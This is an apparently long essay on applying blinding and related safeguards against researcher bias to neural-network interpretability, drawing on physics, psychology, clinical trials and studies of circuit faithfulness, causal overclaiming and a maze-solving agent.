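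Hiding the hypothesis matters most when someone has to put a feature into words. A labeller typically looks at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they share. Suppose these inputs are mazes in which the cheese always lies in a dead end. A labeller who knows that her colleague hopes for a cheese feature will probably write "cheese", although "dead end" fits equally well. To prevent this, the colleague can keep the hypothesis to himself and mix the feature with unrelated ones, so that she doesn't know which one matters. He must also avoid asking "Does this respond to cheese?" or showing her only mazes that contain cheese. If the labeller is a language model, its instructions can reveal the hypothesis in the same ways.

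Blinding the labellers, even perfectly, can't correct a biased choice of material, so whoever chooses the data and measures needs to be blind to the outcome. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* points out that researchers who compare their own method with its rivals may, perhaps unconsciously, select data or measures that favour it.

### Analysis blinding

Physicists have long hidden outcomes from the people who make the analytical choices. In a 2015 *Nature* essay, *Hide results to seek the truth*, the social psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter urged other sciences to do the same. Under their definition, which Christensen quotes, researchers make every analytical decision and debug every program before they learn the relevant results.

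Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example of blinding. The physicist F. G. Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

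Today a program usually hides the answer by adding an offset. The KTeV experiment measured a small number, written ε′/ε, that describes an asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Its software showed the physicists

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + *C*

where the program had chosen both the sign and the constant *C* at random. The physicists could see how much the value moved when they changed the analysis, but not whether it moved up or down. They revealed the true value one week before announcing it.

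The same method would work for an intervention. Suppose a researcher deletes some activations and wants to know how much farther from the cheese the agent now stops. The true answer is 4 squares, but the program reverses the sign, adds 3, and displays −1. She then excludes mazes in which the agent got stuck, and the display changes to −1.5. She can see that the exclusion changes the result by half a square, but not whether the change helps her hypothesis, so she has to decide on other grounds whether those mazes belong in the study.

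*Laura++* (2017), a software package for analysing particle decays, generates the constant offset from text that the user types in. An analyst who wanted to cheat could recover the offset from the same text, but the method still guards against unconscious bias, which is more common than fraud. A team that worries about fraud can give the text to an outsider.

When physicists search for a rare decay, they often hide data instead of a number. If theory predicts where the decay would show up on a plot, they cover that region with a "box", develop the analysis on the data outside it, and open the box at the end. Roodman notes that they usually make the box somewhat larger than necessary so that they can also set the final boundaries without bias. A researcher who suspects that one layer tracks the cheese could develop her analysis on the other layers and examine that one last.

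A plot can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. The BABAR experiment compared how two kinds of particle decay over time, and anyone who saw both curves on one plot could estimate the difference by eye. The team therefore displayed one curve in reverse and shifted both by a hidden amount. They also banned plots that laid the fitted curve over the data, because the smooth curve would have revealed the asymmetry. In interpretability, a map of the agent's paths after an intervention could similarly reveal the intervention's effect.

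Psychologists have adapted these methods for experiments on people. In *Flexible Yet Fair*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers divide the work between a data manager, who alters the data, and an analyst, who designs the analysis. They recommend shuffling the outcome among participants and leaving the other variables unchanged. In a study of whether intelligence predicts school marks, the data manager would shuffle the marks. Any remaining link between the two would be due to chance, but the analyst could still see outliers, missing values and relationships among the predictors.

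Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, add that the shuffle should follow the experiment's design. If each person took part under only one condition, the data manager shuffles outcomes across people. If each person took part under several, shuffling outcomes within each person preserves the differences between people.

A maze experiment usually has the second design. A researcher runs the agent twice in each of 200 mazes, once with the cheese activations intact and once with them deleted. For each maze, the data manager tosses a coin and swaps the labels of the two runs if it lands heads. The researcher can study all 400 paths. She might discover that the agent starts beside the cheese in 30 mazes, or that some runs end in an endless loop. She can drop those mazes, change the cut-off, or measure path length instead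 of success. When she is satisfied, she freezes the code, the data manager restores the labels, and she runs the analysis once.

A preregistered plan would have made most of those changes awkward. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers complain that preregistration treats a sensible response to odd data the same way as a hunt for significance. Both depart from the plan, so both make the test exploratory. A blinded researcher can respond to the data and still run a confirmatory test. They recommend using the two methods together, so that researchers fix the hypothesis in advance but can change the details of the analysis while blinded. MacCoun and Perlmutter add that researchers can find unexpected patterns in masked data that give them new ideas.

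Blinding also helps keep researchers from scrutinizing unwelcome results more than welcome ones. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen took part in a large project that repeated published experiments, and the original researchers raised many of their objections only after they had seen the results. Some of the objections were reasonable, but by then nobody could weigh them impartially. People also tend to look harder for errors in code when they dislike the output. An interpretability researcher will probably search for a bug if an intervention does nothing, but start writing the paper if it works. If researchers had to finish debugging before seeing the result, they would search equally hard in both cases.

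### When shuffled labels give the game away

Shuffling works only if the analyst doesn't know what normal data look like, and an interpretability researcher often does. Suppose she has already seen the intact agent reach the cheese in 98 per cent of mazes. Of the 400 paths, 54 per cent reach the cheese, and half came from the intact agent. She can therefore work out, without seeing a label, that the success rate after the deletion must be 2 × 54 − 98, or 10 per cent.

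Roodman describes a physics method that would partly fix this, in which someone mixes an unknown amount of simulated data into the real data and removes it at the end. The data manager could similarly add an unknown number of extra intact runs, so that the researcher could still tell that something was disrupting the agent, but not by how much. The leak matters little for an effect this large, because no reasonable cut-off would hide a fall from 98 to 10 per cent. Shuffling is most useful for modest effects, where the choice of cut-off could decide the conclusion and the pooled data reveal less.

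Blinding is harder when a researcher doesn't know what she is looking for, because she can't say what to hide. Roodman raises this problem for physicists who scan their data for any unexpected bump that might be a new particle. They have no single region of the data to hide, yet he thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, and some statistically significant bumps have turned out to be artefacts. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) argues that traditional blinding may be unsuitable for many searches for new physics. It also says that published papers often fail to explain how blind the researchers were. Someone who browses a network for interesting features is in the same position as these physicists.

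### Releasing information in stages

Sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, suits people who will eventually need the information that could bias them. A DNA examiner has to compare a trace from a crime scene with a suspect's profile. If the trace is faint or contains DNA from several people, an examiner who has already seen the profile may mistake noise for the suspect's markers. Under sequential unmasking, she interprets the trace and records her conclusion before she sees the profile. If she later changes her interpretation, the record shows her original conclusion and what she had learned since.

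An interpretability team could release information about the maze agent in the same way. The researcher would begin with a feature's activations and the mazes that trigger it, and write down a description. Next she would see how the agent behaves when someone moves the cheese. Last, she would learn that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. If her description changes from "cheese" to "upper right corner" only then, readers can tell that the training history, not the activations, prompted the change. The new description may well be better, but it needs a separate test.

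This procedure interferes with exploration much less than a full blind, because the researcher eventually gets all the information. It works only if the team can withhold that information from her for a while, which isn't possible if she trained the agent herself and already knows it.

### Does blinding change results?

Physicists have indirect evidence in favour of blinding. Roodman examined about 14 measurements of the relative lifetimes of two kinds of B meson, a short-lived particle, and found that they agreed more closely than their stated margins of error would predict. Agreement that close would occur by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time. One explanation is that physicists kept looking for mistakes until their result matched earlier ones. Roodman thinks the pattern is suspicious, but he doesn't draw conclusions about any single measurement.

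*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* (Dukkipati, Chihi and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct comparison, using mice with a mutation that causes a form of motor neurone disease. One experimenter measured a type of connection on the nerve cells that control muscles, without knowing which mice had the mutation, and found no significant difference. The same person later measured the same slices of tissue, mixed in with others, knowing which mice had the mutation. The connections in the mutant mice then appeared about 20 per cent smaller (*p* = 0.0017). The experimenter didn't know that the study was about blinding.

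The comparison is striking because the tissue and the experimenter stayed the same. But it involved only one person, who did the blinded measurements first, and Dukkipati and colleagues say that the raw measurements were not dramatically different. Finding one result significant and the other non-significant also doesn't prove that the two differ. In another part of the study, blinded measurements gave conflicting results. Connections in mutant mice seemed 8 per cent smaller when experimenters measured about five per cell, but 16 per cent larger when they measured two or three.

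Clinical trials provide much more data, although the results conflict. Researchers often express the effect of blinding as a ratio of odds ratios, which is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one. An odds ratio below 1 means that treated patients had lower odds of a bad outcome, so the ratio of the two is below 1 if unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2012) studied trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors had found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would on average have reported about 0.51.

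Comparisons between different trials tend to show a smaller effect of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) combined four analyses that pooled subjective and objective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01, or practically no effect. The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), published in the *BMJ*, found no difference on average between trials with and without blinding.

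These results can be reconciled, because trials that blind their assessors may differ from those that don't in their patients, drugs or care, and such differences can hide a bias or mimic one. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial avoids this problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) concluded that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials but only low certainty from those between trials. However, trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, and their organisers may have arranged this because they expected bias. In that case, 0.64 would exaggerate the problem in ordinary trials.

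Only some of this evidence applies to neural networks. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients' accounts of their own health were inflated by 0.56 standard deviations when they knew which treatment they were getting. A maze agent has no expectations about an ablation, so it shouldn't show a comparable effect. The findings about assessors are more relevant, and suggest that blinding helps most where people make judgements, such as when labelling features. If a script counts how often the agent reaches the cheese, a researcher's knowledge of the condition can't distort the count, though it can still distort their choice of script.

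Clinical research offers little evidence about blinding the people who choose analyses. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, a study of dental and oral health trials, aimed to measure the effect of blinding the data analyst but found too few trials that had done so. Blinding the principal investigator made no detectable difference. MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves describe the effectiveness of blind analysis as an empirical question, and the case for it in interpretability still rests mainly on the argument that a researcher can't favour a result without seeing it.

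### What blinding cannot repair

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the emotions in the photographs. A blinded analyst would have got the same result, because the error came from comparing a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of comparisons, not from what the researchers hoped to find.

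*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and reports a version with a language model. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a model that turns text into activations. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether its activations were related to the sentiment of each review. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than one would expect from an untrained network.

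The correlations are easy to fix because they would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe is harder to fix because it succeeded on an untrained network, as the travel-time probe did on an untrained random projection. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations.

A researcher who received this untrained network with no label, and no idea what her colleagues expected, would still honestly report that it represents sentiment. Blinding would help only if she also received a trained network and had to analyse both in the same way. If she reported sentiment in both, her colleagues would know that the finding did not depend on training. The untrained control exposes the error, and blinding stops her from treating the two networks differently.

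The paper suggests a simple version of such a test, in which a researcher applies the same analysis to the trained network and to 20 randomised ones. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The test requires no retraining, so it is practical even for large models.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability claim can fail, and blinding does little about most of them:

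- **Estimation error** is variation due to the particular data, random seed or settings, together with statistical oversights such as missing corrections. Blinding stops a researcher from picking the luckiest seed. It doesn't correct for the number of tests, so a blinded search through 1,000 unrelated channels still turns up false positives.
- **Misspecification** occurs when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A researcher might look for a single direction that represents the cheese in a network that stores its position in some more tangled way. Hiding the result won't tell her that she is looking for the wrong sort of thing.
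- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A blinded researcher would choose among them without prejudice, but still arbitrarily. The remedy is to report all the explanations that fit, or to design interventions that distinguish them.
- **A mismatch between measure and claim** occurs when the researcher measures one thing and reports another. A probe's success on the random BERT shows that sentiment can be read from the activations, not that the network computes it.

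The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of these problems. It also acknowledges that its statistical framework can't prevent a researcher from setting up the question so that her favourite explanation wins. The framework only requires her to declare how she set it up. Blinding helps here, because a researcher who can't see which explanation is winning can't adjust the question to help her favourite.

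### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Even a blinded comparison between two explanations needs a score, and the score may be wrong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, investigated this for circuits. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher replaces the signals outside it, often with signals from a different prompt, and checks how far the output changes. Geng and colleagues used a common version of the score:

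*F* = −average of *D*(*p*_network, *p*_circuit)

Each *p* is a set of probabilities for the possible outputs. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. A higher *F*, closer to zero, means a more faithful circuit.

They compared *F* with a simpler measure, *Q*. On most tasks, *Q* is the share of the circuit's answers to unseen prompts that match the full network's, including the network's mistakes. If circuit A has a higher *Q* than circuit B but a lower *F*, faithfulness (*F*) has ranked the pair incorrectly. All the compared circuits were the same size, so none could score higher by including more of the network.

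Geng and colleagues ran four automated circuit search methods on four language model tasks. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. A judge who picked the more faithful circuit in each pair would have made the same mistakes even if she didn't know who had produced the circuits.

Most of those mistakes were small, with the higher-ranked circuit on average one or two percentage points worse. *Q* came from 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point gap is three answers out of 300. The study set no minimum gap, so some pairs were close to ties, and a new set of prompts might reverse them. Using several scores helps only partly, because three versions of faithfulness all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8 per cent.

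The errors were much larger when the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros. In one experiment, they altered a published circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later date. When they compared pairs of altered circuits, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score 53.4 per cent of the time, and in those cases it was on average about 26 points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the replacement. A circuit normally works with signals from the rest of the network, and a score that removes those signals favors circuits that cope well without them. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and put some of the original signals back. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. The check on new prompts is important because they had up to 50 attempts per pair.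 They warn that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so restoring them diagnoses the problem but does not provide a better score.

A high *Q* also doesn't prove that a circuit is the real mechanism, since a different circuit could produce the same answers. The study partly avoids this limitation by using small artificial networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. On one of them, Geng and colleagues compared the known mechanism with altered versions of it, using zeros as replacements. Selecting by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 72 per cent of the comparisons, and the selected circuits were on average 61 points worse. A team planning a blinded test of a circuit could first try its scoring method on a network like that one.

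## The objection that interpretability is still generating hypotheses

A blinded test needs a hypothesis as well as a score that measures the right thing, and some researchers doubt that interpretability has many hypotheses worth testing yet. Their objection, at its strongest, is that the field has no settled concepts, and without them nobody can fix a hypothesis worth testing. On this view, blinding doesn't suit interpretability yet, because blinding and similar safeguards apply only to tests of fixed hypotheses. A team that adopts it now will put careful work into testing the wrong things.

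### Are the concepts unsettled?

Olah and Jermyn argue from the history of science. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research, which came many decades later. The lines in chemical spectra were also a qualitative finding until Bohr connected them to electron orbitals. Olah and Jermyn say that interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features. Most scientists train in mature disciplines, so they may bring habits to interpretability that only work once a field has settled such questions.

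The historian of science Steinle describes this kind of work more generally in *Entering New Fields* (1997), as experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. He finds them typical of periods in which scientists have no theory or, more fundamentally, no conceptual framework. His later article on the physicist Ampère, *Challenging Established Concepts* (2002), opens with a passage on how experiments change as a field develops. They are poorly defined in a new field and become better defined once scientists have studied it thoroughly, when the possible conclusions narrow to whether something exists and perhaps how much of it there is.

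Sharkey (2025), who is also the first author of the *Open Problems* review, disputes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability is a new field in this sense. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. According to Sharkey, interpretability inherited nearly all of its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mind and brain through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things and that one representation can be spread over many neurons. They looked for the stimuli that excite a neuron most, as interpretability researchers now look for the inputs that activate a feature most. They also burned or cooled parts of the brain to see what would change, much as interpretability researchers ablate activations.

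The disagreement matters less than it appears to. Sharkey concedes that people could reasonably call interpretability pre-paradigmatic if they see it as a branch of machine learning, and he thinks the field has entered a crisis. One of his reasons is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Another is that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a sum of features, can miss features when they are small and may split one feature into several when they are larger. A researcher could find one "cheese" feature in the maze agent with a small autoencoder and several more specific ones with a large one, and have no principled way to decide which result is right.

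So the first premise holds whichever history is correct. But in Sharkey's account, tests also played part of the role that the objection reserves for exploration. Researchers tried to use features from sparse autoencoders for practical purposes, with mixed results, and he thinks a paper on one of these attempts, by Smith and colleagues, tipped the field into crisis in 2025. If he is right, researchers began to question the concept partly because it had performed badly when tested.

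### Can an unsettled field make precise claims?

Olah and Jermyn support the second premise with a contrast from physics. Physicists can use a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against a specific rival because they have good reason to think that one of a few theories is correct. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain the Sun's energy would have missed the right answer because nobody knew about nuclear physics, and by carefully testing the available hypotheses he could only have found which wrong one fitted best.

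A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher thinks the maze agent wants either the cheese or the corner, and considers both equally likely. She then gets a result that has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if it wants the cheese and a 10 per cent chance if it wants the corner. Her probability for the cheese should rise to 90 per cent. But suppose she should have reserved half of her initial probability for explanations she hadn't thought of, and that these predict the result as well as the cheese does. The correct figure is then

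(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32

Blinding wouldn't help a researcher whose error is in her list of hypotheses. She could follow the procedure perfectly and still be far too confident.

A field can be immature while a particular claim in it is precise. For example, anyone can check the claim that deleting certain activations will reduce the agent's visits to the cheese by at least a third in mazes generated by a given program. The check doesn't require a definition of "feature", because the program defines the maze and the cheese, and the researcher can list the activations. The claim that "this layer contains a cheese feature" does depend on that unsettled concept, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it is true. Similarly, early microscopists had no theory of cells, but one of them could have asked a colleague to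 sort unlabelled slides by whether they showed the little compartments.

A defender of the objection can answer that precision is easy and the hard part is finding a claim worth testing. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks an interesting property, and then measure it rigorously. They compare this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo-cult science, which goes through the motions of research without the substance. They give an example from their own group, which tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers inspected the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading. A blinded analyst who saw only the summary statistics would have approved the method.

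The second premise is false as a general claim, because researchers can specify testable hypotheses about a network without settling what a feature is. It still serves as a warning that the hypotheses they can specify may not be the ones that matter. How serious that is depends on how people use the result. If a developer plans to ablate the activations to stop an agent from pursuing something, it matters a great deal whether the ablation works on new mazes, even if nobody can say what the activations represent.

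### Evidence that nobody predicted

The objection would be stronger if exploration could produce conclusive evidence by itself, since researchers would then have less need for confirmatory tests. Olah and Jermyn think it sometimes can. They use the term "signal of structure" for a pattern so complex and detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it, so it must reflect something in the object under study. Examples include the scientist Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah and Jermyn compare the signal to statistical significance, except that the researcher can recognize the pattern as far too striking to be noise without having predicted it.

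They also point out that such evidence can be sound even when it is cherry-picked. Hooke may have looked at hundreds of dull things and reported none of them, but the cells would still be real. The earlier search through 1,000 unrelated channels supports them. Over 100 mazes, the best channel reached a correlation of about 0.3 by luck alone, but fewer than one such search in ten thousand would produce a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.5 can therefore ignore the possibility that she was lucky, even if she can't remember how many channels she checked.

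A pattern that isn't due to luck can still come from a misleading source. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's output. Some methods produce striking maps that mostly reflect the structure of the original image. Similarly, if a researcher in the maze example plots an early layer's activations and sees a crisp outline of the cheese, the outline may only be a copy of the input image, so she would need to check it against an untrained network.

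Knowing that a pattern is real doesn't settle what it means. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue over how to interpret the curve detectors, but that something is clearly there. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative results, and they expect the obvious patterns to run out as a field matures, leaving findings that researchers have to tease apart carefully. An advocate of blinding can accept all of this. Researchers don't need a blinded test to show that a pattern as plain as Hooke's cells exists, but they may need one to confirm a fainter pattern or a claim about what a pattern does.

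### Do safeguards need a fixed hypothesis?

Psychologists have also disputed whether safeguards help when theory is weak. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. When the match is poor, a dated plan does little to improve the theory, and they see little reason to expect that writing the plan will lead researchers to better ideas. In an earlier version, titled *Preregistration is redundant, at best*, they imagine a researcher whose random prediction happens to come true. Nobody would think her "theory" useful for further predictions, and preregistering it wouldn't make it better. When a theory is strong, however, it determines which comparisons to make, and the statistical problems that worry reformers become irrelevant.

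*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a sentence-by-sentence reply on Bayesian Spectacles by another mathematical psychologist, accepts much of this, including that preregistration can't make up for weak theory and that researchers can preregister worthless work. But it argues that the critics have missed preregistration's main purpose, which is to stop researchers from testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, as happens in exploratory work. A hypothesis tested that way naturally does well. The reply grants that old data can support a new theory, as long as those data didn't inspire it. It also challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that leaves no choice about the analysis. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, keep the analyst away from the data.

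The critics' argument only partly supports the objection. If strong theory is what makes safeguards unnecessary, then a field without settled concepts needs them most. Researchers in such a field have no theory to determine which metric or threshold to use, as Mahale's thousands of defensible specifications for one small model show. Lakens (2025) notes a similar tension among opponents of preregistration. Some reject it because theory already determines the comparisons, and others because it doesn't. Anyone defending interpretability's freedom from safeguards has to take the second position. The critics' point that safeguards won't supply the missing concepts still applies to interpretability.

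In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue that many proposals for better science overgeneralise, much like the research they are meant to correct. They ask for formal statistical proof of claims about matters such as using data twice. The demand is reasonable, because using data twice isn't always a mistake. The researcher who searched 1,000 channels can test her best one on the same 100 mazes if she compares it with the best of 1,000 unrelated channels rather than just one. But she has to know how many channels she could have chosen from. If she also looked at plots, changed the measure and dropped some odd mazes, she probably can't say what the right comparison is.

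Other doubts concern preregistration in particular. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* reports that some speakers at a psychology conference suggested exploratory modelers may gain little from it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who builds computational models of learning and reasoning has reservations about using preregistration to show others what a scientist did and knew at each stage. Such modeling resembles interpretability more than a drug trial does, because the model changes as the researcher learns. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, agrees that preregistration works well when researchers can state a clear hypothesis, a main outcome and a method of analysis, but thinks it needs only slight changes to make discovery research more trustworthy. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*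 defends it as a way to reduce flexibility that researchers haven't noticed, and researchers with no firm hypothesis have a lot of that flexibility.

However that argument is settled, the third premise is false for analysis blinding, which requires two conditions to compare but not a finished hypothesis about how they will differ. Suppose a researcher deletes a group of activations with no idea what will happen. If a data manager shuffles the labels of the runs with and without the deletion, the researcher can still browse the paths and choose a measure she hadn't planned to use, without raising her false-positive rate.

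Hiding a colleague's hopes from the person who labels features requires even less, because the colleague only needs to have a hunch and not share it. The objection's premise does hold for someone who browses a network with no comparison in mind.

### When hypotheses become causes

The objection also relies on an assumption about how researchers present their work. If interpretability is still generating hypotheses, its papers should offer hypotheses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each claim, and the method behind it, on one of three rungs that they took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the maze agent, the rungs are:

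- **Association:** certain activations are high when the cheese is near.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes where the agent goes, on average.
- **Counterfactual:** in this particular maze, the agent would have gone to the corner if those activations had been different.

Joshi and colleagues also put on the top rung any claim that a component is necessary or is the only one that does the job. They recorded a gap whenever a claim's wording was on a higher rung than its method, and found one in 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims they could score (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63). The wording was one rung too high in 41.1 per cent of claims, typically because a researcher had patched some activations, seen the output change, and written that she had found "the circuit". It was two rungs too high in another 12.4 per cent, as when a researcher trains a probe and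 concludes that the model "encodes" something. The average gap rate was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for applied work.

Those numbers depend heavily on the rater. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims again from a fixed set of instructions. They found gaps in between 34.4 and 65.6 per cent of claims, and Opus 4.5 found them in only 41.9 per cent the second time. The models agreed moderately about the size of the gap, at 0.56 on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement about the methods was 0.66, above the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance, but agreement about the wording was 0.56, below it. The models were also trained on many of the same texts, so they may share the same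 mistakes.

The coding rules are debatable too. The main annotation placed no method above the middle rung, so any sentence with "encodes", "represents" or "computes" automatically counted as a gap. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which would remove some of the gaps. The raters also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say this scoring measures how readers might misunderstand a claim, not what the researchers meant, and they warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

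Even with those reservations, the study weakens the defence that interpretability researchers are only proposing hypotheses. Many of the claims read as statements about causes, and a policymaker who sees one in an abstract won't know that the researcher meant it loosely. The evidence for blinding is indirect, because the study measured causal language, not whether anyone had fixed the hypothesis or the analysis beforehand. A blinded researcher could write "the circuit" just as carelessly. But a researcher who uses that phrase can't decline a test on the ground that the idea is still taking shape.

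### Loose standards first, strict ones later

Dividing research into stages makes it possible to accept the objection for some stages without accepting it for all of them. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) draws on more than 20 papers he has supervised to divide a project into four stages. First, a researcher chooses a problem. Then she explores, running many experiments and making many plots to gain information quickly. She may start with a vague question, perhaps what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat. The third stage, understanding, begins once she can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. One of his examples is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message in the marker that ends it. In the last stage, distillation, she reduces the findings to a few well-defined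 claims and makes a case that should persuade a sceptical outsider.

Nanda's experience supports part of the objection. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis when they are still exploring. He would rather they try things and follow their curiosity. He also thinks researchers should usually assign most of their probability to explanations they haven't thought of yet.

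His standards rise as the project advances. During exploration, he doesn't mind if a researcher spends days on a single prompt or believes something false for a while, provided she keeps trying to prove herself wrong. Once she is testing a hypothesis, he wants mostly quantitative evidence. If she uses individual cases, she should draw them at random, because it is easy to pick favourable ones unintentionally. The exception is a claim that something exists, for which he accepts one good example. In the maze, a researcher could get the idea of a cheese feature from five striking mazes, but to support the claim she would have to show how the feature behaves in mazes she didn't select.

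Nanda describes self-deception much as advocates of blinding do. He says that too little scepticism feels like doing research rather than like a failing, and that resolving to be more sceptical doesn't help much. He recommends strong baselines, alternative explanations and criticism from colleagues. Random sampling works a little like blinding, since the researcher doesn't choose the examples. But she still chooses the measure and the threshold, and she can see how each choice affects the result.

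The objection therefore applies to exploration, but not once a researcher has a claim she wants others to believe. Nanda notes that people testing a hypothesis often have to go back to exploring because the hypothesis made no sense or the results were strange, so a team that blinds its work as soon as it has a hypothesis may have to unblind it within days. Distillation is a safer point to start blinding, because by then the claims are few and specific, and the researcher already has to convince someone more sceptical than herself.

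### Objective tasks as another check

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a different way to avoid fooling itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would judge its work by progress on measurable tasks related to AI safety, which it calls proxy tasks. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team still does curiosity-driven work, but limits the time for it and then looks for a task to validate what it has found.

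In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team changed its approach. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable form, and he doesn't think he learned much. The team then looked at what the autoencoders could be used for, and found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as probes and steering did better. Nanda now aims to stop and find an objective task after about two weeks of exploration, because he thinks it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" without one.

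An objective task can catch errors that blinding misses, including a poor choice of metric. If the task is to predict what a model will do, a researcher with a wrong explanation should eventually make wrong predictions, even if she reached it honestly. But she can choose the task after weeks of watching what her method does well, which lets her favour her own idea, just as choosing a metric does. The two checks address different errors, so a team could reasonably use both.

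A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks even this check comes too early, arguing that scientists can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. This is the original objection applied to usefulness instead of confirmation. Nanda's compromise is to leave exploration free and ask for the task afterwards, but a deep idea might take much longer than two weeks to prove useful.

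Critics with the opposite concern say that success on a task can show too little. *Balancing rigor and utility* broadly supports the team's new direction but warns that the more researchers optimise for a task, the more it may drift from the goal it stands for. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good score supports a broader conclusion only if other explanations would not have produced an equally good score. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. In the maze, a researcher who thinks the agent heads for the cheese and another who thinks it heads for the upper right corner would both predict every path correctly as long as the cheese stayed in that corner.

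## A test case: tracing the goals of a maze-solving agent

In 2023 Alexander Turner and his colleagues took one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained and searched its internals for its goals. They worked without blinding, but they recorded predictions as they went and published several results that surprised them. We can therefore examine in some detail what blinding would have changed.

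### The agent and its habits

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the agent. The cheese was always in the top-right square when they trained the first version, but could be anywhere in a larger block around that corner for the others. Mini and colleagues chose the version trained with a five-by-five block. An agent that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, so this one had to learn something about the cheese as well.

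The network has 3.5 million weights. It receives a picture of the whole maze and returns a probability for each of four moves and for standing still. Its 15 convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the picture, so they roughly preserve where things are.

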